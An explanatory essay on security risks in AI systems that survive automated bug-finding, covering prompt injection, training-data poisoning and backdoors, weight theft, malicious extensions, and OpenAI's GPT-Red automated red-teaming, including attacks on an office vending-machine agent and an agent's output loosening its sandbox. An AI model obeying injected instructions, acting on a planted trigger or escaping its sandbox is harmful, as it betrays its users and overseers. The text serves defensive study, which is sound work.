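# Security gaps in AI systems that remain after automated vulnerability discovery

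## What automated vulnerability discovery finds and what an AI system consists of

The security of an AI system, such as a chatbot or an automated assistant, depends partly on ordinary code, which contains flaws that an attacker can use to steal data or take over a machine. In 2026, AI models began to find thousands of these flaws, some in software that experts had reviewed for decades. But an AI system also contains a model, which its developers train rather than write. An attacker can often target the model without using any flaw in the code, by feeding it deceptive text, tampering with its training data, copying it, or hiding something harmful in the files that people download with it. Security researchers disagree about the size of the residual risk, which is the risk that would remain if developers found and fixed every flaw in the code.

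### Software vulnerabilities and how people fix them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in code or configuration that an attacker can exploit and a developer can correct. OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment, had one for 27 years. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can send acknowledgements telling the sender which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD failed to reject some impossible acknowledgements, so anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it. An AI model found the flaw, and the developers repaired it in March 2026. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the repair in the public code, where most of the surrounding lines are 25 to 27 years old. The developers fixed the flaw with a single edit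 in one place, adding a condition that skips the bad messages.

After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it by reproducing the problem and judging how severe it is, and then report it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The finder keeps the details private for a fixed time, by convention 90 days, so that the maintainers can act before attackers learn of the flaw. The maintainers write and release a correction, or patch, and users install it, sometimes long afterwards. Many flaws also get a public number, called a CVE, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue.

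Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is cutting that time. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to publish flaws that it reports from January 1, 2027 after 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. The target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limits assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug in the meantime. Many people now have capable models, so when one model can find a bug, it is increasingly likely that another will too.

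### How AI models came to do the finding

Automated tools have long searched for bugs, often by feeding a program malformed inputs until it broke. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a tournament in which programs found, exploited and patched flaws with no human involved. Its successor in 2025, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software, whose code anyone can read. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws in the competition set and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those. They also found eighteen previously unknown flaws in the real software. The average cost was about $152 per task.

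Language models then improved quickly. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, the share of vulnerabilities they found rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Other companies also use AI to find vulnerabilities. TechInformed lists OpenAI's Aardvark, launched in late 2025, and internal agents at Amazon and Microsoft.

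These models work more like a human reviewer than like older scanners, which compare code with a list of known bad patterns. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a product in which the model reads the source code, follows data between components and works out how they interact. It then explains each suspected flaw and how to reproduce it. The model can do this analysis only where there is code to read.

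Maintainers who receive security reports noticed the change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, had been getting AI-written reports that were obviously wrong. Then, one month in early 2026, "the world switched," as Willison quotes him, and the reports became real. Daniel Stenberg of curl, a tool for transferring data, was spending hours a day on them.

### Project Glasswing and the patching backlog

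The main public example of automated vulnerability discovery is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026 with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It was meant to let the people who maintain critical software use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was holding back from general release, before attackers had anything like it. More than 40 other organisations also got access to the model. The worry was as much about exploiting flaws as about finding them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

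Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes two other finds besides the OpenBSD flaw. One was a 16-year-old mistake in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the mistake. In the other, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

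In a first update on May 22, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more member organisations, in more than 15 countries, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities.

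The partners' findings are mostly private. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard for its own scanning of open-source projects, and the results below are as of November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates: everything the models flagged, before any checking | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
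| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms have checked about one in six of the 37,966 candidates, so nobody knows how many of the total are real. The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of those they checked, but that share includes duplicates and "won't fix" cases, where the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check.

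Some outsiders are unimpressed. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger that accompanies the dashboard, up 15 from September. It also found that curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service, which sends findings to willing projects without human review. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. These are fair complaints about how many of the findings matter, but they don't refute AI's ability to find vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck itself grants that AI is an effective tool for this.

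By either count, far fewer vulnerabilities have been patched than found. Anthropic attributes this mainly to a shortage of people to check reports and write fixes, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Companies that scan their own code patch it faster. In three weeks, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

The patch backlog is a serious problem, but it is caused by a shortage of labour, since everyone involved knows what a patch is and where it goes. Clearing the whole backlog would not hinder an attacker who can persuade an AI assistant to forward someone's mail.

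### The parts of an AI system

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on machine learning, treats data and models as the two basic assets and sorts attacks by which asset they start from and which they reach. For instance, altered training data can corrupt a model, and skilful questioning of a model can recover pieces of its training data. For defending an actual product, it is more useful to divide the system into code, training data, weights, deployment artifacts, and runtime behaviour.

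The code of an AI system is much like other code. It includes the web server, the program that loads and runs the model, and the connectors that let the model use other systems. It has ordinary flaws of the kind that automated discovery is meant to find. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) described dozens that the firm Alt Security had found in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Developers had fixed the five that the firm had made public, but many of the rest had not yet been fixed.

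Training data is what the model learned from, first large collections of text or images and then smaller sets of examples that show the model how to answer. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

A deployment artifact is any file or component that developers use to ship or run a model. Deployment artifacts include the model file itself, adapters that adjust a model for a particular job, prompt templates that hold its standing instructions, and extensions that give it new tools. Developers commonly download these from strangers, as they do other software.

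Behaviour when running is what the model does with a given input. It exists only while the model runs, so nobody can store it in a file and inspect it, but an attacker can target it directly by choosing the input.

The parts of an AI system affect one another. Wang and Luan cite work showing that poisoned training data can make it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training set, and that an attacker who has copied a model can use the copy to help recover the original's training data. But they also cite a case in which planting hidden behaviour in a model made it harder to copy.

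### Why a code search has nothing to correct in a model

In outline, developers create a language model by writing a training program that starts with random weights. The program has the model predict the next word of some text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Similar training on examples and ratings of good answers then turns the model into an assistant. A second program runs the finished model. It converts the input to numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates which word is likely to come next.

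That second program is the same whether the model is hard or easy to trick. If someone replaces the weights file with another of the same shape, the assistant may start following instructions from any stranger who writes to it. The code would not have changed, so scanning it before and after the swap would produce identical reports. The scanner might find a mistake in how the program loads the file or handles a very long input, but it could not find the assistant's new behavior, because nobody wrote that behavior into the code.

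Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists the fields in its vulnerability records, including the version of the code, the location of the flaw and the steps that reproduce it. If an assistant forwards invoices to a stranger, a report could include steps that reproduce the behavior at least some of the time, but it could not give a location. The fault is in the weights in some sense, since they determine what the model does, but it is spread across a vast number of values, each of which also contributes to things the model does well.

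A developer can still change the behaviour by training the model further on examples of the right response, and this can help a good deal. Unlike the OpenBSD repair, which uses a specific check to stop a specific bad message, training makes the bad behaviour less likely, including on inputs the developer never thought of. Somebody then has to measure how much less likely it has become.

### The bug-free-code test

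One question separates the two kinds of problem: would the attack still work if all the code did what its authors intended?

If an attack would fail were all the code working as intended, it depends on a software vulnerability, which can in principle be found and patched. If the attack would still succeed, it belongs to the residual risk. "Code" here includes configuration, such as file permissions, and "intended" refers only to what people meant the code to do. The developers of an assistant don't intend it to obey strangers, but that is a hope about how the model will behave, which they can't write into the code.

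Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's email, sorts it, drafts replies and sends them. The company has trained the model further on old correspondence and added a calendar extension it found online.

An attacker who targets the code might send an attachment that exploits a mistake in the program that opens documents to take over the server. If the code were correct, the attachment would be harmless. Such a mistake is a software vulnerability, and a model like Mythos Preview has a good chance of finding it before an attacker does.

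The attacker can also use the training data. The company keeps improving its model with messages from customers' mailboxes, and anybody can send those customers mail. Over some months, the attacker gets messages into the training data that pair an odd phrase with a reply approving a payment. The training program learns from them as designed, so even perfect code would not have prevented the attack. Afterwards, the assistant behaves normally until the phrase appears. Altering training data to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning. Here it creates a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present.

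An engineer whose job requires access to the model weights could copy the file and sell it to a competitor, even if the login system checks her password correctly and the storage system gives her only files she has permission to read.

The calendar extension is a deployment artifact. The model reads the extension's description to know when to use it, and the publisher has added a sentence there telling the model to send a copy of every appointment to an outside address. A search of the extension's code would find no mistake in the description.

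Someone can attack the assistant by sending an email that looks like a routine enquiry but includes text asking the assistant to forward recent invoices. The mail server delivers the message, the model treats the request as an instruction, and the sending function sends the invoices. Each piece of code works as intended, so the attack can succeed without a bug. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content a model reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. It is an indirect one because the instructions arrive in an email rather than being typed by the user. How often such attacks succeed varies greatly with the model and the attacker's persistence.

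### Cases the test does not settle

Permissions are the hardest case to classify. The email assistant could send invoices to an unknown address without asking anyone. If the developers intended this, the code works as designed and the attack counts as residual risk. If they overlooked it, the attack depends on a configuration flaw that they can correct in an afternoon. After the correction, an attacker could still manipulate the model but would obtain less from it. The case of the engineer who sold the weights is similarly unclear, since a stricter company might not have let anyone copy the whole file alone.

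Sometimes the intention itself is wrong. Ghanem points out that an error in the specification, the document stating what a program should do, passes every check made on the program. Anthropic's new disclosure policy allows for a similar case, in which fixing a flaw requires changing a published standard and cannot always be done within 30 or 45 days. It makes more sense to class such a flaw as a software flaw, since engineers call it a vulnerability and can correct it by changing the standard and then the code. Taken literally, though, the test would put it in the residual risk, because the code does what its programmers intended.

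Intentions can also be disputed. Some of Anthropic's "won't fix" cases are real bugs that fall outside what the project undertakes to defend against, and curl's maintainers rejected more than half of one batch of reports as not being vulnerabilities. A malicious extension does exactly what its author, the attacker, intended, so the intentions of whoever installed it are a better guide. The same is true of model file formats that can, by design, run a program when someone opens the file.

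Many real attacks also have several steps, and the result of the test may differ for each. Someone who breaks into a server through a bug and steals a model's weights has still exploited a software vulnerability. Ghanem describes a case that is harder to classify, in which researchers planted a few crafted files in the training data of a code-completion model to steer it towards suggesting insecure code. They didn't need a bug to plant the files, but the code the model suggests creates an ordinary bug in someone else's program. A scanner may well find that bug, while the model continues to suggest insecure code.

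## Three views of the risk that remains

Few security specialists doubt that an AI system with flawless code would still be open to some attacks, but they disagree about how much those attacks matter and what anyone can do about them. Some think most of the danger comes from ordinary security problems, such as flawed code, stolen credentials and excessive permissions, so better bug-finding will remove much of it (the ordinary-security view). Others want to extend the search from code to behaviour, using automated attackers to find a model's failures and further training to remove them (the training view). A third group thinks some weaknesses come with any model that learns from data, and that developers can only limit the damage (the containment view).

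Nearly all of the argument is about prompt injection. Poisoned training data and stolen weights get much less attention.

### The case for ordinary security

Russel Van Tuyl leads more than 50 consultants at SpecterOps, a company that tests its clients' security by attacking them. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026) draws on that work to argue that most of the risk in companies' AI systems comes from familiar mistakes.

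Most companies use a provider's model rather than train their own. They build an application, usually a chatbot, that sends users' questions to the provider and connects to the company's email, documents, customer records or cloud services. Each connection needs an account or an access token, which lets one program use another. An attacker who steals a token finds out what it gives access to, then uses that access to steal more tokens. Attackers used this method long before chatbots existed, but a chatbot keeps many of the tokens in one place.

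Van Tuyl told an interviewer that he mostly finds old mistakes rather than new AI failures. Companies want value from AI quickly, so they connect it to everything and neglect rules they already know, such as giving each account only the access it needs. One of his examples is the attack on Salesloft's Drift chatbot. The attackers needed no AI-specific technique to break into one system, steal the credentials that connected the chatbot to others, and use them to reach sensitive data.

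Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, has had similar experiences. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) complain that many discussions of AI security overlook existing flaws. In one AI service that processed video, the team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a program in which Mythos Preview later found a flaw. An attacker could have used a crafted video file to reach internal systems. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. The team also cites researchers who reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by measuring the length of each piece of text as it crossed the network. The fault was in how the services transmitted their replies, so changing the model would not have helped.

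Even prompt injection may be less of an exception than it looks. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, the bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker (2025) describes it as a delivery mechanism that is "almost never the root cause." On his account, the danger depends on what the injected text can make the system do. In the email assistant that forwards invoices, the bug is therefore the missing permission check, which a developer can fix. Thacker thinks that confusing the delivery mechanism with the root cause leads developers to fix the wrong things first, and admits that it also costs bug hunters like him money.

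Miessler's reply, *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, compares companies that deploy AI assistants to the Pope, who accepts the danger of mixing with crowds because his mission requires it. An accepted risk is still a vulnerability, and people who dismiss it as background noise will stop trying to reduce it. Thacker's approach is a good way to choose immediate fixes, but it is hard to apply when the product depends on the dangerous permission, as an email assistant depends on being able to send email.

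### Whether better bug-finding would be enough

The ordinary-security view also depends on automated discovery being thorough. The best argument that it is comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. For years, automated tools missed some bugs that a skilled person could find by spending months on the search. This favored attackers, because they needed only one such bug and defenders had to find them all. A model that finds whatever a person can find makes these bugs easy to find, which reduces the attackers' advantage.

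Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Mythos Preview matched the best human researchers on every kind of bug, and found nothing that an elite human could not have found. (A zero-day is a flaw that the developer doesn't yet know about.) Mozilla takes this as a sign that Firefox has no hidden bugs of a kind that people couldn't find, because engineers designed it in modules so that people could reason about it. The company concludes that "the defects are finite."

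Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, goes further in the University of Oxford's announcement of her lecture, *The End of Cybersecurity* (2025): "We don't have a cybersecurity problem. We have a software quality problem." She points out that the world has been patching the same types of flaw for nearly 40 years.

Bruce Schneier was unimpressed by Anthropic's data on Project Glasswing, but he agrees with Mozilla here. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) writes that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla can do both, but the patching backlog shows that many volunteer maintainers can't.

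Van Tuyl's experience is good evidence for one half of the ordinary-security view, that attackers exploit ordinary weaknesses. But many of those weaknesses are not the kind that a model finds by reading source code. An access token with too many permissions, for example, may work exactly as its designers intended. Van Tuyl recommends listing every account an AI system uses, checking what each can reach, and removing any access the account doesn't need.

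In *Why AI Security Is Just Application Security* (2026), Viswanath Chirravuri of the technology company Thales argues that the old questions still apply: whether to trust an input, how much access to give, and where a component came from. Yet he also reports that the real weaknesses are in places that his scanners "were never built to see." Someone could accept all of this and still expect rather little from automated vulnerability discovery.

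Attackers may also change their methods as bugs become scarce. In the early 2000s, Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for two months while 8,500 employees learned to design secure software. An article in Lawfare lists the resulting fall in vulnerabilities among the reasons deception became more important to attackers. If the same thing happens with AI systems, fixing their code will make deceiving the model more attractive.

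### The case for searching behaviour

Mozilla's argument does not apply directly to a trained model, because nobody designed its weights as modules that people can reason about. But a developer can search the model's behaviour for flaws by attacking it, and OpenAI thinks machines should do most of the attacking.

Human red teaming is slow, and it produces good examples of successful attacks but too few to train on, as OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red*, that a model trained on a few attacks can learn to resist those patterns but remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. The problem gets worse as models take on more kinds of work, since each kind gives attackers new places to hide instructions.

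OpenAI responds to the remaining risk by training one model to attack others. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes an early version. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond. The model then revises the draft and tries again several times. When it finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the agent. The company calls this a "discovery-to-fix loop", deliberately likening it to finding and patching bugs.

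OpenAI also has reason to expect that it can stay ahead. It can see inside its own models, knows how its defences work, and has a great deal of computing power. Its attacking model can read the agent's step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. OpenAI hopes to find the attacks first, much as Mozilla hopes to do with flaws in code, because finding them has become cheaper for the defender.

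OpenAI trains GPT-Red, the attacking model it announced in July 2026, at the same time as the models that defend against it. The attacker earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and still finish the user's task. They have to finish the task because a model could otherwise become safe by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to find new ones. Wallace and colleagues use many different defenders because the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks when it faced only one.

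OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it reports is its most robust model yet against prompt injection. The company calls the process a "flywheel", in which better models make better attackers, whose attacks make the next models more robust. The most attractive feature of the training view is that this defence should improve with the same advances that help attackers, whereas most defences weaken as attackers get smarter.

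Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that robustness "remains far from solved". They say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and on jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get help that a model should refuse. OpenAI continues to use human testers, layered safeguards and live monitoring.

Critics object that finding vulnerabilities more effectively does not change the system that has them. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security grants that red teaming can catch obvious failures, but says that it doesn't "change the underlying dynamic." He wants much clearer boundaries around what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. "Obvious" is unfair to OpenAI, because its automated attacker found strategies that its human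 testers and outside reports had not. The rest of the objection is harder to answer, because training, unlike a patch, only makes a bad response less likely. The developer also learns little about kinds of attack that the automated attacker never tried.

### The case for containment

The best-known argument for containment is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote it because he kept meeting experienced security professionals who thought prompt injection was a new form of a problem they had already solved.

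The older problem affects websites that keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. A careless programmer may build each query by pasting a visitor's text into a command. A visitor who enters SQL where the site expects a name can make the database run it, and perhaps read or change every record. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

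Prompt injection looks similar. A recruiter's software might ask a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. In both cases, the system treats data as an instruction. But a database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to prioritize their instructions, but the model still has no built-in separation between the two. Filters that block known phrases don't solve the problem either, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

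David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy." In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will always be open to confusion. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker may one day control the model, and use conventional code to restrict what it can do. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may be a poor use of a language model.

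He also fears that generative AI will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. Companies are now building generative AI into most of their applications, and there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query to end the next wave of attacks.

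The comparison is convincing about guarantees, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. A model that obeyed a hidden instruction in one of a million emails and a model that did so in half of them would both lack a firm boundary, but most people would be much more willing to use the first. David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, but that developers can still make it rarer and less harmful.

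Ariel Fogel made much the same argument in June 2026 at Infosecurity Europe, a London-based security conference series. He works for Pillar Security, an AI security vendor, and contributes to OWASP, which publishes guidance on securing applications. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, because nothing reliably separates the privileges of the developer's instructions, the user's questions and the material an agent retrieves. The danger has grown because a deceived agent can take a whole series of actions, rather than just giving a bad answer as a chatbot would.

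Fogel's warning applies to containment too. A common precaution is to let an agent run only commands from an approved list, but in some attacks the list helped the attacker because it already included the necessary commands. In others, the agent's own output changed the limits of the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to confine it. Fogel still recommends containment, with monitoring and automatic shut-offs that work as fast as the agents do. He also doesn't rule out that future models, or the software that runs them, could enforce a firm separation.

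The security company HiddenLayer applies the argument to more than prompt injection. It sells products for monitoring and controlling AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In *Claude Mythos*, an article on the company's site, Purewal (2026) argues that alignment (training a model to behave as its makers intend) reduces risk but should not count as a security control. Limits on a model have to work however the model behaves. Purewal also sees a risk in models and data that come from outside a company. If someone had poisoned a model that writes security fixes, it could spread flawed or malicious code through widely used software. Project Glasswing relies on models to find flaws, and developers increasingly use them to write fixes, so this risk could grow along with automated vulnerability discovery.

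### Organisations that hold two views

OpenAI holds both the training view and the containment view, sometimes in the same article. In its December 2025 post on Atlas, it describes its search for attacks in detail, then says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." It advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check the agent's requests for confirmation carefully, and give it narrow tasks.

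Three months later, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the worker will sometimes believe them, so the employer caps the refunds. OpenAI argues that input filters usually miss the more developed attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI also expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist this kind of manipulation better than a person would, although using one won't always be practical or affordable. These positions are compatible because training can make successful attacks rarer while limits on the agent reduce the damage from each one.

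The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. The comparison is certainly imperfect, because copies of a model share the same weights, so a message that fools one has a good chance of fooling many others before anyone notices. Employees differ from one another, and one who falls for a trick can warn the rest.

Microsoft's red team (Bullwinkel and colleagues) combines ordinary security with containment. Besides complaining about outdated software, it advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted input could produce any output. It does not consider this hopeless, because practical security aims to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. The team predicts that today's prompt injections will become much less of a problem without disappearing, as buffer overflows did after layers of defence were added.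 A buffer overflow is an old kind of bug in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than that memory can hold, which sometimes lets an attacker run code.

David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection and separates both from flaws in language models. A processor can label each piece of memory with its purpose and enforce the label, but a language model has no comparable mechanism. If he is right, Microsoft's prediction will hold only if training and containment can make attacks harder without the kind of root-level fix that helped with buffer overflows.

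All of them agree that AI systems should have less access. Van Tuyl wants this because the damage comes from stolen credentials, David C because the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and OpenAI because its training will sometimes fail. Most of them also sell something their argument supports, whether security tests, monitoring products or the agents themselves. The NCSC does not, but it bases its argument on how language models work and gives no measurements of how often they fail.

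### The questions that divide them

Several disagreements turn on facts that people can check:

- Does training against automated attackers also protect a model from attacks they never tried? The training view depends on it. If a fresh idea regularly restores the attacker's success, containment matters more.
- Do safeguards against misuse hold when the user is the attacker? A person attempting a jailbreak controls the whole conversation and can keep trying, and restricting the model's access to email or files does nothing about a harmful answer.
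- Can developers detect tampering with training data? A backdoor may stay hidden until a particular phrase appears, so an automated attacker could test a model for a long time without finding it.
- How much theft of models would correct code and tight permissions prevent? They could stop many thieves from taking the weights, but a paying customer can still collect a model's answers and train another model on them.
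- Can anyone establish that a downloaded model, dataset or agent extension is safe? If scanners can do it, the methods of ordinary security go a long way. If they can't, buyers need trustworthy records of where each component came from, or must limit what it can do.
- Can restrictions on an agent prevent serious harm while leaving it useful? Containment is a weak answer if the only safe agent is one that can't do its job.
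- Which attacks are already causing losses outside the laboratory? If most still begin with stolen credentials and neglected permissions, Van Tuyl is right about where a company should spend its money today, though attackers may move on once those routes close.

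## Can resistance to injected instructions be trained into a model?

Training has made the newest models much harder to misdirect. On a test that both Anthropic and OpenAI use, an injected instruction works on the best of them about once in a thousand tries. On a harder test, a stronger attacker misdirected an agent built on the same model more than half the time. OpenAI plans to find attacks first and train models to resist them. This will work only if the resistance carries over to attackers not used in training, and so far it does so partly.

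### How a model ends up following the wrong text

The program that runs a language model converts everything the model will read into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an email assistant, the sequence might start with the developer's instructions, continue with the user's request for a summary of the inbox, and end with the text of forty emails. The model then predicts one token after another, and if those tokens form a command to send an email, the program sends it.

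Markers in the sequence show where each part begins. The markers are tokens too, and they affect the model's behavior only because it learned in training that it should usually follow instructions after some markers but not others. An instruction in an email may look just like one from the user in grammar, tone and relevance to the job. An injection succeeds when this resemblance makes the model follow the instruction even though the marker makes it less likely to.

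A developer could train a model to ignore every instruction in the material it retrieves, but that model would be a poor assistant, because people ask agents to follow the installation steps in a software project or do what their boss asks in an email. The model has to work out whether the user would want a particular instruction followed, and a clever attacker writes instructions that seem to be part of the task.

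Some attacks imitate the private working that many current models write out before they answer, which goes into the same sequence as everything else the model reads and writes. An early version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, discovered these "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, and their success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95 per cent or more. OpenAI puts the rate against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol below 10 per cent, a big improvement, though against an attack it already knew about.

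### What adversarial training does

Adversarial training teaches the model to make this judgement by example. The developer sets up a practice task, such as summarising an inbox, and plants an attack somewhere in the material. After the model attempts the task, a checker records whether it resisted the attack and whether it completed what the user asked for, and the training program adjusts the weights to make both more likely. After many rounds, the model should have learned something more general than a list of bad phrases.

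The aim has a simple mathematical form. Let L(θ, t, a) be a score that is high when a model with weights θ, working on task t, gives in to attack a or fails to do the task. The developer wants the weights that solve

min over θ of the average over t of [ max over a of L(θ, t, a) ]

In words, the developer looks for the model that does best, on average across tasks, against the worst attack anyone could make on each task. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum, because the possible attacks include every text an attacker could write, so developers use the best attacks they can find instead. The trained model is then strong against those attacks and any that are similar enough for the training to transfer, and only testing can show how similar they need to be.

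The method predates GPT-Red. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) described how the company had hardened Gemini 2.5, in part by training it on injections generated by automated attackers. OpenAI mostly added scale. It trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest runs for turning a raw model into a product. It also built a large set of practice environments, each with rules about what the attacker controls, such as part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool.

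### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red's attacking skill generalised to scenarios and goals it had not trained on. The company rebuilt the environments of a public hacking competition and had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the humans. Because the figures count scenarios, they reflect persistence as well as skill, which favours a program that doesn't get tired. Still, the gap is wide enough to support OpenAI's claim that human testing alone can't keep up.

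In a more realistic test, GPT-Red attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office that was run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red first got a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on, where it could see which tools the agent used in response to each attempt. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards when it published the results.

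Practising on a good copy of the live system was enough for GPT-Red, which never had access to the system's internals. An outsider may be able to do the same with any commercially available agent.

In a third test, GPT-Red faced ten scenarios it had not trained on and tried to make a coding agent leak private data in each. It succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI prompted that model to attack, and it used fewer tokens. So the specialised training gave GPT-Red an advantage that good instructions alone did not give a general model.

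### How well the trained models defend

OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors to train every main model since GPT-5.3, and each release has resisted attacks better than the one before. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest direct test, it failed a sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no sign that the model achieved its score by refusing legitimate work.

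In a direct attack, a user tries to override the developer's rules in the conversation itself. The email assistant is exposed to indirect attacks, which arrive in the content it reads, and these succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 3.77 per cent against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna, three models in the same family. The rate for Sol is about 75 times its rate for direct attacks. Direct attacks are probably easier to resist because the developer always outranks the user, whereas a model reading an email must use the content without obeying instructions in it, except where following them is appropriate.

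By September, OpenAI had also improved resistance to indirect attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of them, up from 96.23 per cent for Sol. Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks.

These are very good numbers, but the attacks came from the same line of automated attackers that OpenAI used in training. OpenAI did test the models in environments they hadn't practised in, but this only checks whether they recognise GPT-Red's style of attack in a new place, and other attackers may use a different style.

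### The Gray Swan benchmark

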